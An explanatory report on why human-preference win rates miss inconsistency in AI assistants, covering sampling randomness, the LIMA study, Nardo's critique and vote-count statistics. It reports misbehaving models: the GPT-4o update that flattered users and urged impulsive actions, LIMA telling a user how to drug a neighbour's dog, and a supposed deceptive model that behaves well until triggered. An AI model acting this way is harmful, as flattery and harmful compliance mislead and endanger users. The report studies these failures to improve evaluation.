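# Why human-preference tests of AI assistants miss inconsistency across diverse prompts

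## How preference evaluation works and what inconsistency means

Preference evaluation compares two AI assistants. A judge reads a prompt (a message a user might send) and a response from each assistant, then says which response is better, or that neither is. The developer repeats this over a list of prompts, often a few hundred, and reports how often each assistant won. The 2023 LIMA study, for instance, based its main claims on 300 test prompts.

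AI assistants are language models, which *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes as functions from a string of words to a probability distribution over the next word. Developers usually train them in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text, which makes it good at continuing text but little else. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on requests paired with good responses. They often add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely.

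Developers can score an AI assistant's arithmetic and multiple-choice answers against an answer key. But a request for help with a condolence note has many good answers, and a program that scores the note by its overlap with a reference answer will penalise good notes that differ from it. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) argues for asking people because automated metrics track perceived quality poorly on open-ended tasks. Preference tests also seem to pick up things that answer keys leave out. In *LaoBench* (2025), a set of tests in the Lao language, models ranked somewhat differently on open-ended prompts than on questions with fixed answers, which the paper attributes to explanation quality and coherence. Some of the difference may come from the judges, though, since one judge model tended to favour models from its own family.

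### Four steps from prompts to a win rate

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a small but complete example of a preference evaluation. The researchers wanted some human evidence that reinforcement learning had improved a model. For each of 150 prompts, they paired a response from the original model with one from the trained model. Three annotators compared the responses, labeled "Response A" and "Response B", and their majority vote decided the result for that prompt. The researchers reported the percentages of wins, ties and losses, but warned that they had not designed the check as a statistically powered evaluation.

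The developer first draws a set of prompts, and the test doesn't measure how the assistant would respond to any others. The choice of prompts can affect the result considerably. In one comparison in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), the leads of three teams judged responses to their own team's prompts and to the other teams' prompts. One model's advantage was largest on one particular team's prompts, regardless of who was judging.

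Next, each model writes a response to each prompt, usually just one. The test doesn't record the other responses the model could have written.

The judge may be a paid annotator, a specialist or a language model that stands in for a person. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) treats both human and automated judging as ordinary practice, and works through an example with only 80 prompts. The judge picks the better response, but the verdict doesn't record how much better it was or whether either response was good. If two responses recommend the same dangerous dose of a medicine, the better-written one wins. Some tests let the judge reject both responses. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote on pairs of responses, one of the four buttons means "both bad". But *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), which analyzes 135,634 of these votes, combines "both bad"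 with ordinary ties. Together they make up 27.5% of the total, and that figure doesn't distinguish a pair of excellent answers from a pair of useless ones.

Finally the developer averages the verdicts into a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. Lee drops the ties and writes p for the probability that a judge prefers model B to model A. The preference margin is then

δ = p − 1/2,

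which is zero when judges have no preference between the models overall. Suppose B wins 120 comparisons out of 300, loses 90 and ties 90. With ties dropped, its win rate is 120/210, or 57%, and δ is about 0.07. If each tie counts as half a win, the same verdicts give 165/300, or 55%. Published figures differ on this, so a win rate means little until one knows what happened to the ties. Under either convention the average no longer shows which prompts B lost. They might be a scattering of close calls, or they might be nearly all the medical questions in the set.

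### Why the same prompt can get different answers

An assistant generates text partly at random. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and has the model compute new probabilities. Small early differences can grow because each token affects the ones after it. If "Yes" has a 60% probability as the opening word and "It" has 30%, most users will read an answer that begins with a plain yes, while a sizeable minority will read one that begins "It depends". Assistants that search the web also vary because two searches may return different pages.

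An assistant can respond to the same prompt in different ways, so the useful quantity is its per-prompt success rate, the probability that a sampled response to that prompt is acceptable. For example, one hypothetical assistant might always give an acceptable response on 80% of prompts and never on the other 20%, while a second has an 80% success rate on every prompt. A test that samples one response per prompt can't tell them apart, because both will look acceptable about four times in five. The difference matters to a user, because asking again never helps on the first assistant's bad prompts, while the second assistant can fail on any prompt.

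Developers can switch this randomness off by having the software always choose the most probable token. Repeated answers to an identical prompt then match or nearly match, but a slight change to the prompt can still change the answer.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

Inconsistency here means unwanted variation in behaviour, and it can arise between repeated samples, between equivalent wordings, or between kinds of prompt.

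Repeated samples from a model can vary, so a user who asks the same question twice may get different answers. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 270 requests for advice that real users had typed to chatbots and gave each request ten times to each of five models, including commercial models current in spring 2026. One prompt asked whether HTTPS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser's address bar, makes a website safe. Two answers from Claude Opus 4.7 each scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality, but they disagreed. According to one, HTTPS guarantees encryption and also validates the site's domain, while according to the other, it guarantees only encryption. A judge who saw only one of these answers would have had good reason to approve it. Such cases were a minority, as Claude's ten answers agreed on 249 of the 270 prompts by the researchers'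 automatic measure. The model with the most consistent answers, Llama 4, also had the lowest average quality, so agreement between samples doesn't prove that they are right.

An assistant can also give inconsistent answers to equivalent wordings of the same question. Suppose one person asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and another asks how soon to throw out leftover rice. If the assistant tells the first three days and the second a week, at least one of them has bad advice, and neither has any way to notice. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, reworded under strict checks that the meaning had not changed, with sampling randomness switched off. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than five percentage points, but for some models up to 23% of questions went from right to wrong or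 from wrong to right. The average can hide these changes because they offset each other. If rewording spoils 100 answers in a thousand and corrects another 100, the average stays the same even though 200 answers have changed. The effect also appears in multiple-choice tests with only four options. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models on average gave two or more different answers to 15% to 30% of questions across six wordings.

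An assistant may also be reliable on one kind of prompt and unreliable on another. In the security study, Kim and colleagues found that factual errors were concentrated in categories with many prompts that depend on one precise fact, such as whether a product has a particular feature. Llama 4 wrongly stated that Google's office suite can automatically delete the accounts of inactive users, and it once misinterpreted "dox" (to publish someone's private details) as the antibiotic doxycycline. Someone who has had good general explanations from an assistant will tend to trust its description of a settings menu just as much. Some variation is expected, since no assistant is equally good at everything. It becomes unwanted when a requirement that the developer intends to apply everywhere, such as not inventing product features, is met only for some kinds of prompt.

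Plenty of variation is harmless. Two requests for a birthday poem should produce different poems, and Faghih and colleagues grant that variability can be desirable in creative work. A factual answer can come as a list or as a paragraph. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) offers a sensible test for factual answers, in which an automated judge decides whether two answers carry the same core information even though the words differ. Questions of opinion are harder to classify. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports an experiment in which one model answered the same 44 questions about a scientific paper eight times. Its answers varied more when a question called for an assessment than when it asked what the paper contained. The researchers do not count this as a flaw peculiar to language models, because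 human reviewers also differ more on matters of interpretation. That seems fair, although a user who asks once and reads one confident assessment will not know how much the answers varied.

It is not always clear whether two answers are inconsistent. Kim and colleagues describe two highly rated answers about file permissions in Linux that agreed on the default settings, but only one recommended stricter settings for private data. The answers do not contradict each other, but two people who followed them would end up with differently protected files. Whether to call this inconsistency depends on whether a good answer had to include the stricter advice. Evaluators have to decide that and write it down before they can measure inconsistency.

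### The prompt population and its long tail

This report concerns how an assistant behaves across the prompt population, which is all the prompts people actually send, now and in the future, each weighted by how often it occurs. Chatterji and colleagues count about 2.6 billion messages a day to the consumer versions of ChatGPT alone in June 2025.

The same researchers sort messages into 24 categories, and three broad groups (practical guidance, information seeking and writing) cover nearly 80% of conversations. Finer categories are much smaller. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) grouped its users' prompts by topic and found 600 clusters. The largest held 1% of the prompts, and the sizes quickly fell below half a percent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found over 3,000 distinct work tasks in conversations from November 2025, with the ten most common making up 24%. If the other tasks shared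 the remainder evenly, each would account for roughly one conversation in 4,000. These rare kinds of prompt are called the long tail, and together they make up a large part of what users ask.

How rare a failure seems also depends on whose prompts are counted. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a paper also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest single topic in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations. Religious questions formed a separate theme only in Nigeria and Pakistan. The standard category of "practical guidance" would not separate a question about religious practice from one about symptoms. The participants were online gig workers who chose to share their histories for pay, so the percentages do not describe whole countries, but the data still show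 that standard categories can hide differences in what people ask. A failure that looks negligible in the worldwide total can be a daily problem for people who often send that kind of prompt.

There is some reason to expect assistants to do worse on rare prompts than on common ones. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), failures on rare information are systematic and arise in part from how training data are distributed. Rare prompts don't always involve rare information, since people also ask common questions in odd ways, but the two overlap enough that it is risky to assume good results on popular prompts carry over to rare ones.

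The mix of requests that users send also changes over time. Writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT messages in the year to July 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reports a shift from conversation towards long-running tasks that Claude carries out largely on its own. Developers outside the large companies lack real traffic to draw on and often turn to public collections of chatbot conversations. *How2Everything* (2026) documents that the mix of requests in these collections differs systematically from that of ChatGPT.

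Even with its heavy traffic, OpenAI ran into trouble in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, one of the models then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally did well in the company's prepared tests and in a small user trial that included side-by-side preferences. But the updated model flattered people, fed their anger and urged them into impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company concluded that its prepared tests had not been broad or deep enough. Thin coverage does not fully explain the failure, because user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and more votes of the same kind might only have confirmed the mistake.

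Suppose an assistant wins 57% of its comparisons on 300 prompts. If those prompts were drawn at random from the population, the figure supports an estimate, within a margin of error, of what judges would prefer on average. But a kind of prompt that makes up one message in a thousand, or 2.6 million messages a day at ChatGPT's scale, will probably be missing from the sample. Beyond this average, someone about to rely on the assistant needs to know what the 57% implies about its behaviour on those messages, and about its second answer to a prompt it handled well the first time.

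## The LIMA study and the dispute over its 300 test prompts

In May 2023, researchers at Meta AI and three universities published *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which includes a preference evaluation that people still cite and argue about. They fine-tuned LLaMa, a Meta language model with 65 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on only 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. They then compared the resulting assistant with five others on 300 prompts. All six assistants are long obsolete, but developers still run tests of the same design.

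### The claim about format

LIMA stands for "Less Is More for Alignment", where alignment means training a model to behave as its users want. Zhou and colleagues wanted to test their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pre-training, and that alignment then teaches it which formats to use when talking with users. For example, a pre-trained model might continue a question about sourdough with a good answer, a forum rant or five more questions, because its training text contained all of these. On this view, fine-tuning mainly teaches the model to choose the good answer. The researchers inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pre-trained model "sufficiently".

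LIMA's training set contained 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 pieces of fiction from Reddit, 200 examples the researchers wrote themselves, and 50 adapted from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, while the answers kept to the style of a helpful assistant. In 13 examples the answer partly or fully refused a harmful request.

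If the hypothesis is right, LIMA should be competitive with assistants that had far more post-training. One of them, Alpaca 65B, was fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model on 52,000 examples, so comparing it with LIMA comes close to isolating the effect of fine-tuning. The other four, OpenAI's DaVinci003 and GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, had different pre-training, so when LIMA loses to GPT-4, the cause could be GPT-4's pre-training, its post-training or both.

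### The comparison on 300 prompts

The researchers split into two groups, and each group wrote 250 prompts based on their own or their friends' interests. Group A's prompts went into the training data and a 50-prompt development set. After discarding some problematic prompts, the researchers used 230 of Group B's for the test and added 70 question titles from Reddit. They acknowledge "significant contact" between the groups, which led to visible similarities between their prompts. Most of the test prompts therefore came from close colleagues of the people who wrote a fifth of the training examples, rather than from messages that users actually send.

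Each model generated one response per prompt, using random sampling. Crowd workers then saw a prompt with two responses. They were asked to imagine that they had a super-intelligent assistant and needed help with the question, and to say whether either answer was significantly better.

| Rival | LIMA wins | Ties | LIMA loses | Wins plus ties | Win rate, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% | 67% |
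| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% | 56% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% | 44% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% | 24% |

The wins, ties and losses come from the paper's chart. The last column is calculated from them and does not appear in the paper.

LIMA did clearly better than Alpaca with 1/52 as many training examples, which is the best evidence in the table for the corollary. Its lead over DaVinci003 is so narrow that it could be due to chance. Ranking the rivals by how often they beat LIMA gives the same order whether the judges are crowd workers or GPT-4. The paper does not break down the votes by kind of prompt, so it doesn't show which kinds LIMA lost on.

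### Failures that the votes did not show

Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 randomly chosen responses individually, without comparing them to another assistant's. They labelled each one a fail, a pass or excellent, according to how well it met the prompt's requirements. Half were excellent, 38% passed and 12%, or six responses, failed. The paper gives no margin of error, but the Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 24% for the assistant's failure rate. The researchers noticed no trend among the failures, but six cases would be unlikely to reveal one.

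They also checked whether LIMA did worse on prompts unlike anything in its training data. Seven of the 50 were of this kind, so they found 13 more. LIMA failed on four of these 20. The researchers acknowledged that the sample was small but thought performance looked similar to the overall figure. That may be right, but by the same formula the interval for four failures in 20 runs from about 8% to 42%, so the result would also fit a failure rate three times the overall one. Unfamiliar prompts make up much of the long tail, so this uncertainty applies to a good part of what users would send.

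The test set also included 30 potentially sensitive prompts. LIMA responded safely to 24 (80%) and unsafely to six, which gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 37% for unsafe responses (again, this calculation is not in the paper). Four of the six unsafe responses were to the ten prompts with malicious intent. LIMA refused to give out a celebrity's address, but it was more likely to respond unsafely when the user only implied the harm. When one user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

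A judge who followed the instructions might well have voted for that answer. Judges were asked which answer best satisfied their own needs, and someone who wants to drug a dog needs the name of a drug. The researchers do not report the vote results for the sensitive prompts.

LIMA's most obvious weakness was in conversation. Its training data contained only single prompts with single responses. When the researchers held ten live conversations with it, it failed in 15 of 42 turns, and in six of the ten conversations it stopped following the user's requests within three exchanges. They then trained a new version with 30 dialogues added to the original 1,000 examples and repeated the ten conversations from the same opening prompts. This version failed in one of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. Turns in one conversation depend on each other, so 42 turns are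 weaker evidence than 42 separate prompts, but a fall in the failure rate from 36% to 2% is unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison on 300 prompts could not have revealed this problem, because each test ended after one response. The scores in the table are for the version trained without the 30 dialogues, which often failed to follow the conversation by the third message.

The researchers had already found a similar gap in their preliminary experiments. An early version answered many questions well but could not consistently follow prompts that specified the answer's structure, such as a summary in bullet points. They added six examples with such constraints, and the responses to a few test questions improved greatly. Those six are part of the final 1,000.

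Both repairs support the hypothesis, since 30 dialogues could hardly have taught a model to converse from scratch. They also suggest that a good average doesn't mean quality is even across prompts. In each case, LIMA handled most prompts well but one whole kind badly, and the researchers discovered this by testing prompts of that kind.

Zhou and colleagues state that LIMA is less robust than commercial products. They write that "an unlucky sample during decoding" (the token-by-token writing of a response) or a prompt designed to cause trouble can often produce a weak answer, but they do not give a rate.

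LIMA also reports an experiment on what makes training examples useful. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on different sets of examples, sampled five responses to each test prompt, and had ChatGPT grade each response for helpfulness from 1 to 6. More varied prompts and better responses in the training data raised the scores, but increasing the amount of data up to sixteenfold did not. The paper reports average scores but not how much the five responses to one prompt differed. The extra data could therefore have made the models steadier, with fewer very bad answers and fewer very good ones, without changing the average. Only responses that used headings, bullet points or numbered lists could receive the top mark, so the scores partly measured format.

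### Nardo's critique and the replies

Cleo Nardo criticized the study in *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Several readers replied, and the exchange covers most of the arguments for and against this kind of test.

One complaint was about the abstract's claim that LIMA's responses were equivalent or preferable to GPT-4's in 43% of cases, which counts every tie as a success for LIMA. A tie meant only that the judge found neither response significantly better. Nardo estimated how the votes would have split without ties by assuming that the strength of judges' preferences follows a bell curve and that ties come from a band around the middle. By this estimate, LIMA would have won 64% of the votes against Alpaca, 54% against DaVinci003, 45% against Bard, 34% against Claude and 29% against GPT-4. Counting each tie as half a win gives nearly the same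 figures.

Nardo is right, because a reader who sees 43% will imagine near parity, when judges significantly preferred GPT-4 about three times as often as LIMA. The paper reports wins, ties and losses separately, so the problem is in its summary and anyone can correct it. One commenter pointed out that any competition with GPT-4 was impressive because it was the best model available, but this defends the result and not the way it was counted.

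Nardo's more important objection concerned the purpose of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers use people's choices between responses to build the scoring system that guides training. Nardo argued that developers designed RLHF to make harmful, abusive or false responses less likely, not to win votes on a test set. An assistant could win more votes than its rival and still abuse the user in a tenth of its answers.

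This objection is only half right about RLHF. The method learns from people's preferences, so its most direct effect is to make responses more preferable. But developers also rely on it to suppress bad behaviour, and here the objection holds, because LIMA's vote counts cannot show whether training on 1,000 examples suppresses bad behaviour as well as RLHF does. The paper's only relevant evidence is its check on 30 sensitive prompts, in which a fifth of the responses were unsafe.

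Nardo dismissed this safety check because the researchers had chosen most of the test prompts themselves. The post cites Schneier's law, a saying from computer security that anyone can design a system that they themselves cannot break. Nardo concluded that the check shows only that the researchers were not clever enough to break their own model. This overlooks the fact that they got unsafe responses to six of the 30 prompts without any special effort. The choice of prompts does weaken the 80% figure, because 30 prompts chosen by someone else might have given a very different one.

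Nardo also asked why the researchers had not run the safety check on the other assistants, and this criticism is harder to answer. Without a comparison, nobody knows whether 80% was good or bad for 2023. The five other assistants had already responded to all 300 prompts, including the sensitive ones, so the researchers would only have had to read another 150 responses.

Finally, Nardo complained that the paper contained no standard benchmarks, which are published sets of test questions used to compare many models. Nardo suggested several, including MMLU for general knowledge and TruthfulQA for common falsehoods. One commenter objected that human evaluation was generally better than most benchmarks, because nobody knows how much a model's score reflects test questions that leaked into its training data, and because the questions are often badly made. Another said fine-tuning was very unlikely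 to change a model's MMLU score, and Nardo agreed that MMLU did not test alignment.

Ruder's *the evolving landscape of llm evaluation* supports the worry about leaks. It describes models that repeat questions from two mathematics benchmarks word for word, including some from the test portions. Human votes can mislead too. Reiter (2025), in *good leaderboards gamed*, was discouraged that large developers had been gaming both a respected programming benchmark and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes. LIMA's 230 home-made prompts at least had the advantage that no rival could have trained on them.

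If models learn their knowledge in pre-training, LIMA and Alpaca should have about the same amount of knowledge, since they share a pre-trained model. A knowledge benchmark such as MMLU would have tested that prediction much more directly than votes on 300 prompts. But it would have revealed little about consistency, which was Nardo's own concern, because a benchmark score is also an average and usually rests on one answer per question.

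The post ends with a theoretical argument that Nardo labels as personal opinion. A pre-trained model has learned to imitate all sorts of writers, including dishonest and harmful ones. A small set of good examples cannot rule these out, because a deceptive character would also behave well until something triggered it. Nardo therefore suspects that simple fine-tuning cannot ensure good behaviour.

One reader replied that the hypothesis was never about ensuring anything. Nardo then relied instead on the corollary that a small set of examples tunes a model sufficiently, but conceded that the researchers had not defined "sufficiently". Perhaps 80% safe was enough for them. The reader's point is sound, but it also limits what a developer could learn from the hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns where a model's abilities come from, and a model with every ability it needs to answer well may still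 answer badly a fifth of the time.

Another commenter noted that "99.7% aligned" can mean either that 99.7% of responses are good or that there is a 99.7% chance the assistant will always be safe, whoever writes the prompts and however many they send. Under the first meaning, an assistant gives a bad answer about once in 333 messages, or nearly eight million times a day at ChatGPT's scale in mid-2025. LIMA's test addresses only the first meaning, and 300 prompts are too few to measure a failure rate that low. Few people would demand the second from a recipe assistant, but the distinction explains why the two sides could disagree about whether the result on the same 300 prompts was good.

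### Small-data fine-tuning after LIMA

Later researchers confirmed that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples can work well, but cast some doubt on the reason. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) selected the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from Alpaca's 52,000. They fine-tuned one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on these and another on LIMA's 1,000 hand-picked examples. With GPT-4 as the judge, the copy trained on the longest responses won 46% of comparisons and lost 28%. Careful selection by hand may therefore matter less than Zhou and colleagues thought, but with a 13-billion-parameter model, the LIMA-trained copy won 44% of comparisons and lost 36%.

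Zhao and colleagues used five test sets, including LIMA's 300 prompts, and their results show how much the choice of prompts can matter. They trained one model on the 1,000 longest examples from another collection, Evol-Instruct, and compared it with the LIMA-trained model. The Evol-Instruct model won 46% to 31% on LIMA's prompts and 64% to 21% on a test set called Self-Instruct, which are win rates of 60% and 75% with ties excluded. Neither test set alone would have revealed this difference. The researchers also ran the factual and reasoning benchmarks that Nardo had found missing from the LIMA paper, and their models matched or beat the LIMA-trained ones.

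An experiment in *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) bears more directly on consistency. The researchers fine-tuned copies of one of Meta's assistant models on 1,000 examples each, using a different prompt style for each copy, and then tested every copy on several styles. Each copy improved on prompts in its training style but generally got worse at following instructions in other styles. It also became more likely to comply with harmful requests, especially those written in its training style. A developer who tested only in the training style would see the improvement and miss the decline elsewhere. The LIMA researchers chose varied training prompts, which should have reduced the risk of such a decline, but the similarities between their training and test prompts would have made any decline harder to see.

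According to *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), most support for the hypothesis had been informal and indirect. The researchers isolated the superficial part of what a model gains from alignment, added only that part to the pre-trained model, and compared the result with the fully aligned model on mathematics, safety, toxicity and truthfulness. They concluded that alignment is "not entirely superficial".

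*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) traces part of the dispute to undefined words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", which critics had used to challenge the hypothesis. The researchers propose measuring the length of the shortest program that gets strong performance on a task from a given model. After post-training, much shorter programs reach the same performance. This suggests that post-training makes existing abilities easier to use, which is close to what Zhou and colleagues meant. The result does not show how reliably an assistant will use those abilities on an ordinary user's prompt.

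The hypothesis remains influential, and some accounts claim more than the LIMA study found. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it a dominant perspective and cites LIMA among the evidence that about 1,000 examples suffice for "robust alignment", yet Zhou and colleagues had listed lack of robustness among LIMA's limitations. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) introduces LIMA by comparing two kinds of student. Those who cram from hundreds of poor examples panic when an exam question is worded slightly differently, while those who have understood a few good examples can cope. But the LIMA researchers never tested their assistant on reworded versions of the same prompt.

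## What a win rate averages away and how many judgements it needs

A win rate is an average over prompts. Let w(x) be the probability that model B wins on prompt x, and let π(x) be that prompt's share of all the messages users send. Leaving ties aside, B's win rate over the prompt population is

p = Σ π(x) w(x),

where the sum runs over every prompt. The share of votes that B wins on a test set is an estimate of p.

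Each verdict records which response won but not by how much, and adding the verdicts up into a win rate also discards which prompt each one came from. The same win rate can come from a slight disadvantage on every prompt or from complete failure on one kind of prompt.

### A chatbot that abuses one user in ten

Nardo's example in *MetaAI*, a chatbot that beats its rival but abuses the user in a tenth of its answers, comes without win rates, but it is easy to supply some. Suppose the chatbot wins 60% of comparisons when it behaves and loses every comparison in which it is abusive. Its overall win rate is then

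0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54.

If a chatbot abuses users in 10% of its responses, loses all of those comparisons and wins 60% of the others, its overall win rate is 54%. A harmless chatbot that won 54% of the time on every prompt would have the same score. If the abusive chatbot wins 65% of the other comparisons, its overall win rate rises to 58.5%, so it beats its rival in both cases. At 65%, it could abuse users in up to 23% of its responses and still win more than half of all comparisons.

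The win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. Suppose that, for a user, a response slightly better than the rival's is worth 1 point, a slightly worse one is worth −1, and an abusive one is worth −20. If the chatbot is abusive on 10% of prompts and wins 60% of the rest, it gains an average of 0.18 points per prompt from its other responses and loses 2 from the abusive ones, so users would be much better off with the rival.

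About 30 of the 300 responses would be abusive, so anyone who read the responses would notice the problem at once, even though the win rate hides it. A developer can therefore learn more from a preference evaluation by reading the responses that lost, although this doesn't help with faults too rare to appear in the test.

### Why one response per prompt cannot reveal inconsistency

A test with one response per prompt can't tell apart an assistant that sometimes fails on any prompt and one that always fails on certain prompts, no matter how many prompts the test uses.

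Suppose an evaluator draws each prompt independently from the prompt population, samples one response, and marks it a success or a failure. Assistant C has a 90% success rate on every prompt. Assistant D always succeeds on 90% of prompts and always fails on the other 10%. Each of C's marks is a success with probability 0.9. For D, the evaluator has a 0.9 probability of drawing a prompt on which it always succeeds, so each of its marks is also a success with probability 0.9. The draws are independent in both cases. Any particular list of n marks with k successes therefore has probability

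0.9^k × 0.1^(n−k)

for both assistants. Since every possible list is equally probable under C and D, no calculation on the marks can tell them apart, and a million prompts would be no better than 300. The argument works for any two assistants with the same average success rate. It also works for preference votes, with "B wins" in place of "success".

An evaluator can also look at the prompts. If all of D's failures concern tax law, the evaluator will see that pattern, whereas C's failures will be scattered. But if the prompts D fails on have nothing obvious in common, the evaluator has to sample again.

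A second response to each prompt makes the difference plain:

| Result of two responses | Assistant C | Assistant D |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 81% | 90% |
| One succeeds, one fails | 18% | 0% |
| Both fail | 1% | 10% |

D never gives a mixed result, so a single mixed result rules out D. C has about a 96% chance of giving at least one in 16 prompts, since the probability that it gives none is 0.82^16, or about 4%.

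More generally, if s is the success rate on a prompt, the share of prompts on which both responses succeed estimates the average of s². Subtracting the square of the average success rate from that share gives the variance of s across prompts, which is 0 for C and 0.09 for D.

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, study the same problem with biased coins. If many coins are each flipped twice, and head-head, head-tail, tail-head and tail-tail each come up about a quarter of the time, then nearly all the coins must be close to fair, because a mixture of biased coins would produce more matching pairs. They also show that t flips per coin reveal only the first t moments of the biases, which are the averages of s, s² and so on up to sᵗ, where s is a coin's probability of heads.

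Two responses per prompt therefore show how much success rates vary across prompts, but not how those rates are distributed. Suppose one assistant always succeeds on 80% of prompts and succeeds half the time on the rest. Another never succeeds on 4.7% of prompts and succeeds 94.4% of the time on the others. For either assistant, both responses will succeed on 85% of prompts, only one will succeed on 10%, and both will fail on 5%. But only the second assistant has prompts on which asking again never helps. A third response helps distinguish the two assistants, because all three responses will fail on 2.5% of prompts for the first and 4.7% for the second.

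Developers still have a good reason to sample once per prompt if they only want the average. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from sampling different answers to one question, from data noise, which comes from drawing one set of questions instead of another. The law of total variance adds the two together. With N prompts and K responses to each, it gives the average score a variance of

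Var(s)/N + E[s(1 − s)]/(NK),

where E means the average over prompts. If the developer can afford a fixed number of responses, NK, the second term is the same however they are divided. The first term is smallest when N is as large as possible, which means one response per prompt. So unless new prompts are expensive, the most efficient design for estimating the average is the one that cannot separate C from D.

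### How many votes a given margin needs

Even the average can take more votes than a typical test collects. Suppose n judges vote independently and ties are dropped. If the models are equally good, B's share of the votes varies around one half with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). A test at the 5% significance level reports a difference when the share is more than 1.96 standard deviations from one half. For the test to succeed 90% of the time (its power), the true margin must be another 1.28 standard deviations beyond that threshold. This gives

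δ = (1.96 + 1.28)/(2√n), and therefore n ≈ 2.63/δ².

Lee recommends this formula for planning. Because δ is squared, halving the margin quadruples the number of votes.

| Preference margin δ | Win rate, ties dropped | Votes needed, excluding ties | Prompts needed if 21% of votes are ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 70% | 66 | 84 |
| 0.10 | 60% | 263 | 333 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 1,050 | 1,330 |
| 0.02 | 52% | 6,570 | 8,320 |

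The last column assumes one vote per prompt. Ties made up 21% of the votes when Zhou and colleagues compared LIMA with DaVinci003, and Lee also found a median tie rate of 21% among closely matched models on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. Ties are more common when models are close, so they remove the most votes from the comparisons that require the most.

LIMA's narrow lead over DaVinci003 rests on about 132 wins and 105 losses. By a sign test, 237 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time, or 9% with a standard correction for small samples, so the lead is not significant at the usual 5% threshold. The paper does not report this test, and rounding in its percentages makes the counts approximate. LIMA's 99 wins and 126 losses against Bard are also inconclusive, at about 7%. Its win over Alpaca and its losses to Claude and GPT-4 are far too large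 to be chance.

A failure to find a difference doesn't show that two models are equal. The 95% interval for LIMA's win rate against DaVinci003 runs from about 49% to 62%, so LIMA could be slightly worse or clearly better. Even if its true win rate were the observed 56%, a test of this size would reach significance only about 42% of the time. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 810 votes that aren't ties, or a little over 1,000 prompts at the same rate of ties.

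Machine translation researchers ran into this problem earlier. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, examined 4,004 comparisons between translation systems, collected at Microsoft over two years. Each system typically had about 600 human ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. For most language pairs, fewer than half of the comparisons found a significant difference. In English to French, the tests could reliably detect a difference of 3.8 points, but the median difference between systems was only 1.2.

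Wei and colleagues recommend describing a test by its minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference it can reliably detect. By the formula above, a test with 300 prompts and 21% ties has a minimum detectable margin of about 0.105, or a win rate of 60.5%. A developer who wants to detect a 55% win rate therefore knows, before paying any judges, that 300 prompts are too few.

Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and putting the estimate into the formula. In the paper's example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, which implies that the full test needs 731 votes. But the 95% interval for that win rate runs from about 42% to 70%. If the true rate were 70%, the test would need only 66 votes, and if it were 50%, there would be no preference to detect. A pilot this small can show that one model is strongly preferred, but it can't determine the size of the main test. It is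 safer to base the size on the smallest margin that would change the developer's decision.

Developers can collect fewer judgements by stopping early when one model is clearly ahead. They have to plan the interim checks in advance, because checking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false alarms. Wei and colleagues estimate that planned checks would have saved up to 18% of their judgements at the same statistical power. Even with that saving, a margin of 0.02 would still be too expensive for most budgets.

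### Close contests on public leaderboards

Some real comparisons do need this many votes. Lee examined 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 votes each, not counting ties. Six pairs (18%) had margins of 0.10 or less, and their median margin of 0.072 requires about 506 votes. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions, three of the 15 pairs were this close, and their median margin of 0.037 requires 1,878 votes.

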